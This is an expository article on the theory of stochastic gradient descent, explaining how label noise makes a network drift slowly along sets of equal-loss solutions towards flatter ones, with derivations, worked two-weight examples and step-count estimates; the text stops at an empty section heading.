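# How fast gradient noise moves a network among equal-loss solutions, and whether training runs last long enough for it to matter

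## Solutions with equal loss and the noise that moves between them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. Large networks usually have far more weights than the examples can determine, so many different weight settings fit the training data equally well. The randomness in the standard training method can keep moving the network among these settings long after the fit has stopped improving. The network often drifts towards solutions around which the error rises less steeply, but the drift is slow, and a training run may end well before the network has moved far.

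### How training works

The training loss measures how well the network fits its training data. It is the average, over all training examples, of a penalty on the residual. The residual is the network's output minus the correct answer, or label, and a common penalty is half its square.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

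new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out that η must be small for this to work, because the slope at the starting point is a fair guide only over a short distance.

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over the whole training set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it from a small random batch of examples (the batch size is the number of examples in it). The estimate matches the exact gradient on average, but on any particular step it differs by an error called minibatch noise, which is smaller for larger batches.

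An epoch is one pass through the whole data set (*Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations*, 2025). With 50,000 examples and a batch size of 100, an epoch is 500 steps, so a run of 200 epochs is 100,000 steps. Practitioners tend to quote epochs, but the number of steps is more useful here because the slow movement builds up step by step.

Few runs keep η constant. A learning-rate schedule sets its value at each step, and most schedules end much lower than they began. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the example η₀/(1 + αk), where k is the step number and α controls how fast the rate decays. Decay helps because SGD at a constant learning rate generally reaches only a neighborhood of a minimum and then keeps moving around within it. Many runs also use early stopping, which halts training once performance on a held-out validation set no longer improves. This rule depends only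 on validation error, so a run can stop while its weights are still moving.

Two runs with the same code and data can end with different weights because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both. The starting weights are random because, as Duarte and colleagues explain, weights that started out identical would receive identical updates.

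### Why the solutions form a set and not a point

Suppose a network has D weights and must fit n examples, each labeled with a single number. Fitting one example exactly means satisfying one equation. The solutions to one equation in three unknowns normally form a two-dimensional surface, and the solutions to one equation in D unknowns normally form a set of dimension D − 1. Each further independent equation removes another dimension, so n independent equations leave a set of dimension D − n.

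Cooper (2018) proved a version of this count in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. For a network with smooth activation functions and more weights (D) than training examples (n), the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of dimension D − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. The theorem allows this set to be empty, but Cooper ruled that out for a class of feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. If each label consists of ℓ numbers, the dimension becomes D − ℓn. For example, if an image classifier with 11 million weights must reproduce ten output values for each of 50,000 images, its weights must satisfy 500,000 equations, so the zero-loss set has about 10.5 million dimensions.

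The count assumes that the equations are independent, and Li, Wang and Arora (2021) state the condition for this in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. The gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights, one for each of the n training examples, must form a matrix of rank n at every solution. This means that no example's gradient is a weighted sum of the others, so for any chosen example, some small change to the weights alters its output and, to first order, leaves the other outputs unchanged. Two copies of the same image break the condition, because any change to the weights affects both equally. Breaking it does not shrink the set of solutions. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Stop Me Yet* that n examples impose at most n constraints, so at least D − n directions stay free locally.

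The loss around a solution is therefore steep in some directions and flat in others. Cooper proved that, under the independence condition, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) at a solution has exactly n positive eigenvalues and D − n zero eigenvalues, which correspond to the directions along the set.

None of this shows whether the set is connected, but *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) gives a reason to expect large connected pieces. It considers a network just large enough to fit its data, with a single solution apart from reorderings of its neurons. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the function, so a hidden layer of ten neurons alone gives 3,628,800 isolated copies of that solution. Adding one neuron to each layer is enough to join all the copies into one connected zero-loss set.

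An equal-loss manifold is a connected, smooth set of weight settings that all have the same minimal training loss. A network may have several. Solutions on the same manifold agree on the training examples but can disagree on any other input. For example, Jacobsen and colleagues fitted a network to seven data points and sampled solutions that all passed through those points but spread apart elsewhere.

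### A model with two weights

The smallest useful case has two weights, u and v, and one output, f = u² − v². With a target of 1, the loss is ½(u² − v² − 1)², which is zero when u² − v² = 1. This is one equation in two unknowns, so the solutions form a curve, in this case a hyperbola whose two branches cross the u-axis at u = 1 and u = −1.

Suppose one seed starts the weights at u = 0.75 and v = 1.25, where the output is −1. Gradient descent raises u and lowers v. If the steps are small, the product uv stays almost constant, and the run ends very near u = 1.25, v = 0.75. Another seed starts at u = 2.4 and v = 2.6, where the output is also −1, and that run ends near u = 2.6, v = 2.4.

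| | Start (u, v) | End (u, v) | Output at the end | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | (0.75, 1.25) | (1.25, 0.75) | 1.5625 − 0.5625 = 1 | 0 |
| Seed B | (2.4, 2.6) | (2.6, 2.4) | 6.76 − 5.76 = 1 | 0 |

Both runs fit the target perfectly. The starting point alone decided where on the curve each one landed.

The rank condition holds here because the gradient of the output, (2u, −2v), is zero only at the origin, which is not on the hyperbola. With a target of 0, the solutions would instead be two straight lines that cross at the origin, where the condition fails and the set is not a smooth curve.

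The model has only one output to predict, so its solutions can't differ in their predictions. With one such pair of weights for every input feature, it becomes a linear model that Li and colleagues analyze at length. Different solutions of that larger model can give different answers on new inputs.

### Sharpness, and the dispute over it

The two end points differ in how steeply the loss rises around them. This property is called sharpness, and researchers in this field usually measure it by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. In the two-weight model, the trace at any solution is 4(u² + v²), which is 8.5 for seed A and about 50 for seed B. The flattest solution on their branch is u = 1, v = 0, with a trace of 4.

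Researchers look for flat solutions in the hope that they generalize better, meaning that they make smaller errors on data outside the training set. New data produce a slightly different loss surface, and a point in a wide valley should still have low loss after the surface shifts a little. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, describe two further arguments. First, the weights of a flat solution can be rounded without raising the loss much, so the solution has a shorter description, and simpler models tend to generalize. Second, small changes to a classifier's weights move the boundary between classes, so if the loss stays low after such changes, the boundary is probably some distance from the training points.

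The best-known objection, made by Dinh and colleagues in 2017, is that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) starts from this objection. In many networks, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten without changing the function. For a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and a single training input of 1, this rescaling raises the sharpness under squared loss from 2 to about 100, but predictions on new data stay exactly the same. The two-weight model has the same problem, because seeds A and B produce the same output but differ sixfold in sharpness.

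Flatter solutions do not consistently generalize better, even when sharpness is measured in a way that such rescaling cannot change. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) applied one such measure to 56 vision transformers trained on the ImageNet photographs and found that its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to generalization. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with and without regularization such as weight decay and data augmentation. The regularized models often ended up sharper and still did better on test data.

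These comparisons mix models trained with quite different recipes. The drift selects among solutions for one network on one data set, and in that narrower setting the evidence that flatter solutions generalize better is somewhat stronger. Fan and colleagues measured the size of the low-loss region around trained networks and found that, when they held the data fixed and varied the batch size, larger regions went with higher test accuracy. But the correlation can fail when networks are trained on different amounts of data. A network trained on all 60,000 images of the MNIST handwritten digits also fits any 1% of them. On the loss for that 1%, it sits in a much smaller region than a network trained only on the 1%, yet it generalizes far better.

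Theoretical results are also split. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) constructs convex problems in which a perfectly flat minimum, with zero training loss throughout a ball around it, has a large error on new data while a sharp minimum generalizes optimally. Vardhan and colleagues reply that this construction needs special discrete data and a handcrafted loss. For two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, with labels that depend on a few directions in the input, they proved that the flattest solutions generalize if label noise is low and the network can approximate the true function well. Their guarantee covers only solutions whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the minimum, not moderately flat ones.

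So a run that moves further towards flat solutions is not necessarily better. But the speed of that movement determines which network training produces, whether or not flatness helps.

### Drift along one set, jumps between sets

From u = 1.25, v = 0.75, the two-weight model can move along its branch to u = 1, v = 0 while its loss stays close to zero. To reach the other branch, the weights would have to pass through u = 0, where the output is −v² and the loss is at least ½. Noise can carry them over this loss barrier only through a long run of pushes that happen to point uphill.

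Such runs of luck become extremely rare when the learning rate η is small. Li and colleagues cite a waiting time for jumps between separate basins that grows at least as fast as e^(1/η) steps, whereas the number of steps needed to move along one manifold grows like 1/η². Ignoring constants, which vary from network to network, a learning rate of 0.05 gives 400 steps for movement along the manifold and nearly 500 million for a jump. At 0.01, these rise to 10,000 and roughly 10^43. Some earlier explanations of why noise helps relied on jumps, with large learning rates moving a run out of sharp basins and into flatter ones. That may well happen early in training, when η is high. Slow movement along a manifold is a separate mechanism that doesn't require crossing a barrier.

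Motion along the manifold has two components. Drift is the motion that gradient noise produces on average, and diffusion is the random part. Both need noise that persists after the model has fitted the data. The two-weight model has a single example, so it has no minibatch noise. It moves along its curve only if there is another source of noise, such as label noise, which is a fresh random error added to the target at every step.

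According to Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, an optimizer needs about 1/η steps to reach the manifold and then about 1/η² steps to travel along it. At η = 0.001, that is a thousand steps followed by a million, again ignoring constants. The loss would level off after the first few thousand steps and show almost none of the later movement along the manifold.

Selection among the solutions is finished when the weights are close to a point where the drift vanishes, which for seeds A and B is u = 1, v = 0. A run with η = 0.001 might stop after 50,000 steps because the validation error has leveled off or the computing budget has run out. By these rough estimates, that is fifty times as long as fitting the data takes, but only a twentieth as long as selection takes. Did the noise or the seed determine the run's final weights?

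## Why the drift speed goes as the learning rate squared

Whether the noise or the seed determines a run's final weights depends on how fast the weights drift. The drift per step is proportional to η², where η is the learning rate. One factor of η is the step size, which scales every weight update. The other comes from the noise, which pushes the weights off the manifold by an amount whose variance is proportional to η.

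### Shaking across the valley, pushing along it

Near the manifold, the loss looks like a long valley with a level floor. Let s be the position along the floor and x the distance from it. A simple loss with this shape is

L = ½ h(s) x²

where h(s) measures how steep the walls are at position s. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, but the valley can be narrow in one place and wide in another.

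Suppose training uses label noise of +δ or −δ. Each SGD step then changes x in two ways. The gradient pulls x back towards zero, and the label error adds a random kick:

new x = (1 − ηh) x + η × kick

Under squared loss, a label error of ±δ changes the gradient by ±δ times the gradient of the network's output, so the change has mean zero. With a single training example, the squared length of the output gradient equals h, so the variance of the change is δ²h.

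After many steps the variance of x settles at a value V. Each step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²δ²h, so V must satisfy V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²δ²h. The solution is

V = ηδ² / (2 − ηh) ≈ ½ηδ²

For small η, V does not depend on h, because a steeper wall pulls the weights back harder but label noise also pushes them harder there, and the two effects cancel. This random walk with a restoring pull is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

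The displacements average to zero, so one might expect them to have no lasting effect. But the slope of the loss along the valley is ½h′(s)x², where h′ is the rate at which the walls steepen with s. This h′ is a third derivative of the loss, taken twice in x and once in s. Since x² is positive on both sides of the floor, the slopes do not cancel. Replacing x² by its average V gives a mean slope of ¼ηδ²h′, and a step multiplies this by −η:

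mean movement along the valley per step = −¼ η² δ² h′(s)

The minus sign means the weights move to where the walls are less steep. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) were the first to derive this effect, in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*.

A real network has many steep directions. Blanc and colleagues stress that label noise moves the weights with the same variance in each of these directions and no correlation between them. The push therefore gives every direction's steepness equal weight, and the sum of the steepnesses is the trace of the Hessian. Noise of a different shape would weight the directions differently, so it generally would not lower the trace.

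At seed A's end point in the two-weight model, u = 1.25, v = 0.75 and h = 8.5. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the typical displacement across the valley is about 0.036. The mean movement along it is about 0.00007 per step, about 500 times smaller, and the flattest solution is about 0.8 away.

Label noise also causes some diffusion along the manifold. Because the kicks point almost exactly across the valley, their component along the manifold is at most of order η^1.5 per step. The sum of random kicks grows as the square root of the number of steps, so over 1/η² steps they produce a movement of at most order η^0.5. The drift covers a distance that doesn't depend on η in the same number of steps, so at a small learning rate label noise moves the network along the manifold almost entirely by drift.

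The drift would be faster if the noise had a direct effect that did not average out. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) separate the two cases in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*. Some noise, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, enters the loss nonlinearly. Averaging over it leaves an extra term that pushes the weights directly, and the resulting motion takes about 1/(ησ²) steps, where σ² is the variance of the noise. A label error changes the gradient in direct proportion to its size, so its direct effect averages to zero. The remaining indirect effect, through V, takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01, which Shalova and colleagues used in a simulation, the motion takes about 1,000 steps with the first kind of noise and 10,000 with the second.

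### Fast time and slow time

The network returns to the valley floor quickly. At seed A's end point with η = 0.01, each step removes 8.5% of x, so a displacement shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 11 steps. At η = 0.001, this takes about 117 steps. The number of steps scales as 1/η, as does the number the loss takes to converge.

Two running totals make it easier to compare runs, including runs in which η changes. Fast time, the sum of the learning rates over the steps taken, determines how far the loss has converged. Slow time, the sum of the squared learning rates, determines how far the network has drifted. Ten thousand steps at η = 0.01 give a fast time of 100 and a slow time of 1. At η = 0.001, the same number of steps gives a fast time of 10 and a slow time of 0.01. So a run at a tenth of the learning rate needs ten times as many steps to fit the data, but a hundred times as many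 to move the same distance along the manifold.

Much of the older theory replaces SGD with a continuous random process. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* that the usual guarantees for this replacement cover only about 1/η steps, which is long enough to describe how the network fits the data but too short to describe its drift along the manifold.

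Blanc and colleagues observed the slower timescale in an experiment on matrix sensing, where a model reconstructs a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. The matrix was 100 × 100 and had rank 5, so specifying it takes far fewer than 10,000 numbers, and the model saw 2,500 measurements. Training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed high without label noise but went to zero with it, over a number of steps inversely proportional to η². This supports the scaling fairly directly, though on a problem where the drift favors the correct solution.

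They saw the same two stages in a small network fitted to points on a line. With label noise, the training loss first fell to near zero, and then, over a much longer period, the fitted curve shortened to a length of about 4.3. Without label noise, its length stayed at about 5.2. This picture of quick fluctuations across the manifold and slow drift along it is now standard, and the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes label noise this way.

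### The two-weight model, worked exactly

The model f = u² − v² with target 1 allows an exact calculation. The algebra below is a worked example, not a published finding.

Let e be the residual at a given step, with any label noise included. The loss is ½e², and its gradient is 2eu with respect to u and −2ev with respect to v. One SGD step therefore gives

new u = (1 − 2ηe) u
new v = (1 + 2ηe) v

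Multiplying the two lines gives a rule for the product q = uv:

new q = (1 − 4η²e²) q

The terms proportional to η cancel, and the rule holds at every step for any η and e. In gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the η² term disappears too, so q never changes.

The product q retains information about the run's seed. On the branch with positive u, each value of q corresponds to exactly one solution, so q identifies the solution the run is heading for. Seed A has q = 0.9375, seed B has q = 6.24, and the flattest solution has q = 0.

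With a clean label, q barely changes, because the residual vanishes as the model fits its target. For seed A at η = 0.01, the entire fit reduces q by about 1%. Label noise of ±δ keeps the residual close to ±δ for as long as training lasts. Each step then multiplies q by about 1 − 4η²δ², and after many steps

q ≈ (starting q) × exp(−4δ² × slow time)

With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, q shrinks by 0.01% per step. The table shows both seeds from the moment they have fitted the target. On the solution curve, the sharpness equals 4√(1 + 4q²).

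| Steps | Slow time | q, seed A | Sharpness, seed A | q, seed B | Sharpness, seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 8.5 | 6.24 | 50.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.34 | 4.9 | 2.30 | 18.8 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.13 | 4.1 | 0.84 | 7.9 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.11 | 4.1 |

If we count selection as finished once the sharpness is within 1% of its minimum, seed A needs about 26,000 steps and seed B about 45,000. At η = 0.001 they would need 2.6 million and 4.5 million. If a run stopped after 10,000 steps at the higher rate, we could still clearly tell which seed it came from.

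These figures slightly overstate the time. The residual contains both the label error and the model's displacement from the valley floor, so its average square is a little more than δ². The ratio of the two is close to 1/(1 − ηh/2). For seed B, ηh starts at 0.5, so q at first decays a third faster than the table assumes. The correction shrinks as the run reaches flatter parts of the curve, and over the whole run it reduces seed B's step count by about 6%.

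Related identities hold in larger models. In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) studied linear regression in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. They showed that writing each coefficient as a difference of two squares can give exactly the same trajectory. In their theorem, every minibatch step multiplies a squared starting scale by a factor of the form 1 − x², where x is the learning rate times the slope of the batch loss for that coefficient. If the run converges, it ends very nearly where gradient flow would have ended from this smaller starting scale. A larger learning rate thus makes the network behave as though its initial weights had been smaller. The theorem covers runs that converge to an exact fit, so the factors approach 1 and the shrinking eventually stops.

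Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, give a similar rule for a network with two trainable layers. For every hidden neuron, they take the squared length of its incoming weights and subtract the square of its outgoing weight. This difference changes only by η² times a sum over the steps taken. From that, they proved that label noise carries every neuron clear of its starting weights after

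384 √(log m) / (σ² η² √m)

steps, where m is the number of neurons and σ² is the variance of the label noise. Quadrupling the width roughly halves this time. The formula includes its constants, which is rare in this literature, but it marks the point at which the neurons have moved noticeably away from their initial weights. They may be nowhere near the end of the selection by then.

### From a local estimate to a limiting equation

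The valley argument uses the value of h′ at one point, so it holds only while the weights stay near that point. Blanc and colleagues proved their theorem under this restriction, starting a network within a distance η^0.5 of a zero-loss solution and following it for η^−1.6 steps. If the trace has a nonzero slope along the manifold at that solution, with high probability the weights move away by at least a constant times η^0.4 and the trace falls by an amount of the same order. If the slope is zero, the weights stay within η^0.44.

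These exponents fit the derivation, since a speed of η² per step for η^−1.6 steps gives a distance of η^0.4. At η = 0.01, the theorem covers about 1,600 steps and a distance of about 0.16 times the unknown constant. At η = 0.001, it covers about 63,000 steps, but the distance falls to about 0.06 times the constant. The theorem therefore establishes the direction and speed of the drift, but not over a fixed distance. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, add that the proof requires the movement to be too small to change the model's predictions.

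Damian and colleagues extended the argument by joining many local stretches together. They describe label-noise SGD as approximate gradient descent on a modified loss

L + λR, with λ = η × noise variance / batch size

where the regularizer R is close to a quarter of the trace of the Hessian when η is small. A step on this loss moves the weights along the manifold by about ηλ times the slope of R, so the natural timescale is 1/(ηλ) steps. With fixed noise and batch size, this is again 1/η².

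Their proof follows the run for stretches of at most about η^−1.5 steps, leaving aside logarithmic factors. Over each stretch they compare it with plain gradient descent on the modified loss and show that this loss falls by at least a certain amount. Only a limited total fall is possible, so the number of stretches is limited too. The result is a bound of order

η^−1 λ^(−1−δ′)

on the number of steps before the run comes close to a point where the modified loss is nearly stationary. The exponent δ′ is at most ½ and depends on how flat the loss may be near its minima. With noise and batch size fixed, the bound lies between η^−2 and η^−2.5. This is an upper limit, so it does not imply that the drift is slower than the valley argument predicts. It also guarantees only that the run passes near such a point at some step, and the run could leave again.

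Their approach also works when η is not tiny. For larger η, the regularizer R penalizes the steepest directions more than in proportion to their steepness. A direction of steepness h pushes the weights 1/(1 − ηh/2) times as hard as in the small-η formula, the same factor that speeds up seed B. The factor becomes infinite at ηh = 2, where each step back toward the valley floor overshoots so far that the weights no longer settle.

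Li and colleagues replaced the chain of local estimates with a single equation for the whole path. They measure progress in slow time, where one unit is 1/η² steps, and track the solution that gradient flow would reach if the noise stopped at that moment. In the two-weight model, this amounts to tracking q. The gradient of the training loss cannot change this solution, because moving along the gradient flow does not change where the flow ends. The large, fast part of the motion therefore drops out, and only the effect of the noise remains.

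The mathematics comes from a 1991 theorem by Katzenberger about random processes that a strong force holds near a manifold. Li and colleagues showed that SGD fits the theorem's framework and calculated the quantities it needs from the derivatives of the loss. They proved that, for any fixed slow time T, the distribution of the weights after T/η² steps approaches that of a process Y(T) on the manifold as η goes to zero. (The process has to stay within the region where gradient flow leads back to the manifold.) For label noise, Y follows

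dY/dt = −¼ × projection of the gradient of tr(c × Hessian)

Here t is slow time, tr is the trace, and c is the ratio of the noise covariance to the Hessian, which is δ² for label errors of ±δ at batch size 1. The projection keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the manifold. According to Shalova and colleagues, the rest has no lasting effect because if the noise pushes the weights off the manifold, the much stronger gradient of the training loss returns them over the following steps.

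This equation has no random term, which is consistent with the estimate that diffusion vanishes at small η. For the two-weight model, where the trace is 4(u² + v²), it gives dq/dt = −4δ²q, the same decay that the exact step-by-step rule produced.

A proof in the limit as η goes to zero does not bound the equation's error at η = 0.01. According to Gu and colleagues, a proof technique they developed for a distributed version of SGD gives the first quantitative bound on this error.

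### Why an exponent is not a finishing time

Li and colleagues fix T first and then let η go to zero. If η is small enough, their theorem predicts where a run will be at slow time 1 or slow time 100, but it does not establish how much slow time the selection needs to finish.

The same gap appears in their main application, a version of the two-weight model with one pair of weights for every input feature, where only a few of the features matter. Label-noise SGD needs far fewer examples there than plain gradient descent from large initial weights. They prove that for almost any starting weights and any error tolerance, there are a T and a threshold η₀ for which label-noise SGD meets the tolerance after T/η² steps at any learning rate η below η₀. This is a strong result about what training eventually finds, but it gives no size for T or η₀, so it can't be used to decide how long to train.

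*Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) criticizes the earlier limit results as asymptotic and nonquantitative. Damian and colleagues give a more explicit bound, but their notation omits factors that may grow as powers of the number of examples and the number of weights. For a network with millions of weights, these factors could matter far more than the exponent of η.

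In the two-weight model, T is ln(starting q / final q) / (4δ²). When δ = 0.5 and the sharpness has to come within 1% of its minimum, T is about 2.6 for seed A and 4.5 for seed B. Reducing δ to 0.05 raises both numbers a hundredfold. The scaling with η is the same in all four cases.

A larger model has a further complication, because the drift proceeds at different speeds in different directions. Suppose the run is near the flattest point it can reach, and let s be its distance from that point in one direction along the manifold. The trace is then roughly its minimum plus ½as², where a measures how sharply the trace itself curves in that direction. According to the label-noise equation, s decays as exp(−¼ca × slow time). At a constant learning rate, reducing s by a factor F therefore takes

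4 ln F / (c a η²) steps

The two-weight model has only one direction along its curve, with a = 16 and c = δ², which again gives the rate 4δ². A network with millions of directions has a different a for each. The weights settle early along directions where a is large, and the drift finishes last along the direction with the smallest a. A direction with a hundredth of the curvature takes a hundred times as long. If the trace does not change along some direction, the drift does not move the weights along it, and the seed's influence remains.

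A small case from Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues shows how the data control this. Their model squares each weight, so every coefficient is positive or zero. Suppose there is a single training example with two positive input values, x₁ and x₂, and a target of 1. Many pairs of coefficients fit it exactly. If x₂ is larger than x₁, the flattest solution uses only the first coefficient and sets the second to zero. A calculation like the one for q shows that, under the half-squared loss, the second coefficient ends up decaying at a rate of 4δ²x₂(x₂ − x₁) per unit of slow time. With x₁ = 1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the decay takes the following times:

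| x₂ | Steps for the second coefficient to shrink by a factor of e |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 |
| 1.1 | 91,000 |
| 1.01 | 990,000 |

The learning rate and the noise are the same in every row. As the two inputs become more alike, the solutions become more nearly equal in sharpness, so the drift toward any particular one weakens. When the inputs are equal, all the solutions have the same trace, and there is no drift toward any of them.

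For larger versions of this model, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues analyze a continuous-time form of label-noise training and prove how fast the coefficients decay. Each coefficient that is zero in the flattest solution decays exponentially, at a rate set by how much the sharpness would rise if that coefficient were slightly different from zero, so the coefficient with the smallest rise decays most slowly. They also require the label noise to be weak enough, because above a certain level it drives every coefficient to zero, including those that are nonzero in the correct solution.

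For nonlinear networks in general, the guarantee is much weaker. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, note that a flow that always moves down the slope of the trace cannot stay on a steep slope forever, because the trace can't fall below zero. For any tolerance ε, the slope must drop below ε at some time before (starting trace)/ε², measured in the flow's own time. However, a small slope does not prove that the run is near the flattest solution.

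Gatmiry and colleagues obtained a real finishing time for a narrower class. Their networks have two layers, the second of which stays fixed, and an activation function such as x³ + x. The number of training examples cannot exceed the number of input features. For these networks they proved that, at a small enough learning rate, label-noise SGD comes within ε of the lowest possible trace from any starting point. Apart from minor logarithmic factors, it needs about

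log(1/ε) / (η² σ²) steps

multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss and the starting weights. The logarithm means that extra precision is cheap, since going from 1% to 0.01% only doubles this factor.

The constant can be large, partly because the time limit they prove for the flow is inversely proportional to μ, a number that measures how different the training inputs are from one another. If all the inputs are perpendicular and have length 1, μ can be 1. Two inputs of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99, which makes them nearly duplicates, reduce μ to 0.01 or less and raise the limit at least a hundredfold. The limit also depends on the activation function. For x³ + x, one term of the limit is 81 times the starting trace, divided by μ. Actual runs may finish much sooner than these worst-case limits, but image and text collections contain many near-duplicates, so the slow cases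 are plausible.

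## Which kinds of noise keep the drift going

The step counts for seeds A and B are based on label noise of constant strength, but the noise in ordinary training may not stay constant. The drift speed is proportional to the variance of the gradient noise, so if the noise fades as the network fits its data, the drift slows too, and a longer run may add almost no further drift.

### Minibatch noise vanishes at an exact fit

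Under squared loss, the gradient for one example is its residual times the gradient of the network's output on that example. If the network fits every example exactly, all the residuals are zero, so every batch gives a gradient of zero and the weights stop moving. Damian and colleagues note that minibatch SGD that starts at a zero-loss solution stays there, even if that solution generalizes badly. Label noise keeps the residuals away from zero, so the weights keep moving.

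In a real run, the noise shrinks as the network approaches an exact fit. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, models this with a noise variance that is at most a constant times the loss. Shalova and colleagues analyzed a version of minibatching in which each example enters each batch independently. They proved that the remaining noise is too weak to matter on the usual timescale when η is small. As η goes to zero, the weights after any fixed multiple of 1/η² steps are still at the solution that gradient flow would have reached from the starting point. Adding label noise to minibatching restored the drift, which lowered the same quantity as it does with label noise alone.

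### How far a clean fit can move the weights

At a learning rate above zero, the weights do drift a little before the residual disappears. The two-weight model gives the size of this effect. Each step multiplies q by 1 − 4η²e², as before. With a clean label, the residual e shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηh per step, where h is the curvature across the valley. The squared residuals therefore form a geometric series with a sum of about e₀²/(2ηh), where e₀ is the first residual. The total fall in ln q is

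4η² × e₀²/(2ηh) = 2ηe₀²/h

If h changes during the fit, using its smallest value gives an upper estimate of the fall. With clean labels, η = 0.01, e₀ = 1 and h = 4, the fall is 0.005, so q shrinks by 0.5% however long the run lasts. Label noise with δ = 0.5 shrinks q by the same amount in 50 steps and then continues to shrink it. Lowering η both slows the clean-label movement and reduces its total.

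This calculation shows only the effect of a vanishing residual, because training on one example has no minibatch noise. Now suppose there are two examples, with inputs 1 and 2, outputs u² − v² and 2(u² − v²), and targets 1 and 2. The same hyperbola fits both. If training starts at u² − v² = 2 and uses one random example per step at η = 0.01, q shrinks by at most about 1.8% on average, compared with at most about 1.3% under full-batch gradient descent. Minibatch noise therefore adds over a third to the movement, which still stops once the model fits both examples.

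Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, found a similar pattern in models with one pair of weights for every input feature. The solution that gradient flow reaches in these models depends on the starting scale α of the weights. A small α leads to sparse solutions, in which few coefficients are far from zero, and a large α leads to solutions that spread the fit over many coefficients. Pesme and colleagues proved that a continuous-time model of SGD ends, with high probability, where gradient flow would have ended from the smaller scale

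α × exp(−2η × mean square of the feature × area under the loss curve)

The area is the training loss added up over fast time. If the loss falls more slowly, the area is larger and the solution is sparser. In one comparison, two SGD runs on the same data differed only in their random sampling, and the run with the larger area had the lower validation loss. Another test, with 40 examples and 100 features, used the losses recorded in an SGD run to compute the smaller starting scale. Plain gradient descent from that scale reached nearly the same solution as SGD.

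A lower learning rate does not strengthen the bias. It makes the loss fall over more steps, but the bounds that Pesme and colleagues prove on the area do not depend on η, while the exponent has η as a factor. The area is larger when the problem itself is slow to train. For example, weights that start close to zero are near a saddle point, where the gradient is tiny, so the loss takes a long time to start falling.

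The area is finite, so the total effect is finite too, but it can still be large. Under an additional assumption about how far the weights can move, Pesme and colleagues show that the ratio of the effective scale to the actual one falls as a power of α. Minibatch noise can therefore substantially influence which solution the network first reaches, but it does not keep the network drifting afterwards.

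### Noise that persists

In the formula of Pesme and colleagues, label noise adds a constant to the loss. If the noise stays equally strong, the area under the resulting curve grows for as long as training lasts. But the formula assumes that the run eventually converges, so strictly it applies only if the label noise fades out.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show that, under constant label noise, training their model with squared weights approximately solves the Lasso, a standard regression method that adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients to the squared error. The strength of the penalty is proportional to η times the variance of the label noise. The noise leads training to the right set of nonzero coefficients, but it also keeps them fluctuating around their Lasso values, by an amount that scales with the square root of the penalty strength.

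Their experiment separates the effects of random batches and label noise well. They used 40 examples and 100 features, four of which mattered, and ran gradient descent and SGD, each with and without label noise, from the same starting point with a learning rate of 0.1. Both methods missed the sparse solution without label noise, but recovered it to a precision of roughly 0.0016 with label noise of variance 0.001. In this model, at least, random batches didn't substitute for label noise or noticeably add to its effect.

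Dropout noise also persists when the network fits the data exactly, because switching off inputs or neurons changes the output. But persistent noise does not always favor flat solutions. For the linear model with pairs of weights, Shalova and colleagues calculate that dropout on the inputs lowers a weighted sum of the squared coefficients (u² − v²)², whereas label noise lowers a weighted sum of u² + v². In the two-weight model, the coefficient equals 1 everywhere on the solution curve, so dropout does not produce its usual fast drift.

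### When the network cannot fit every example

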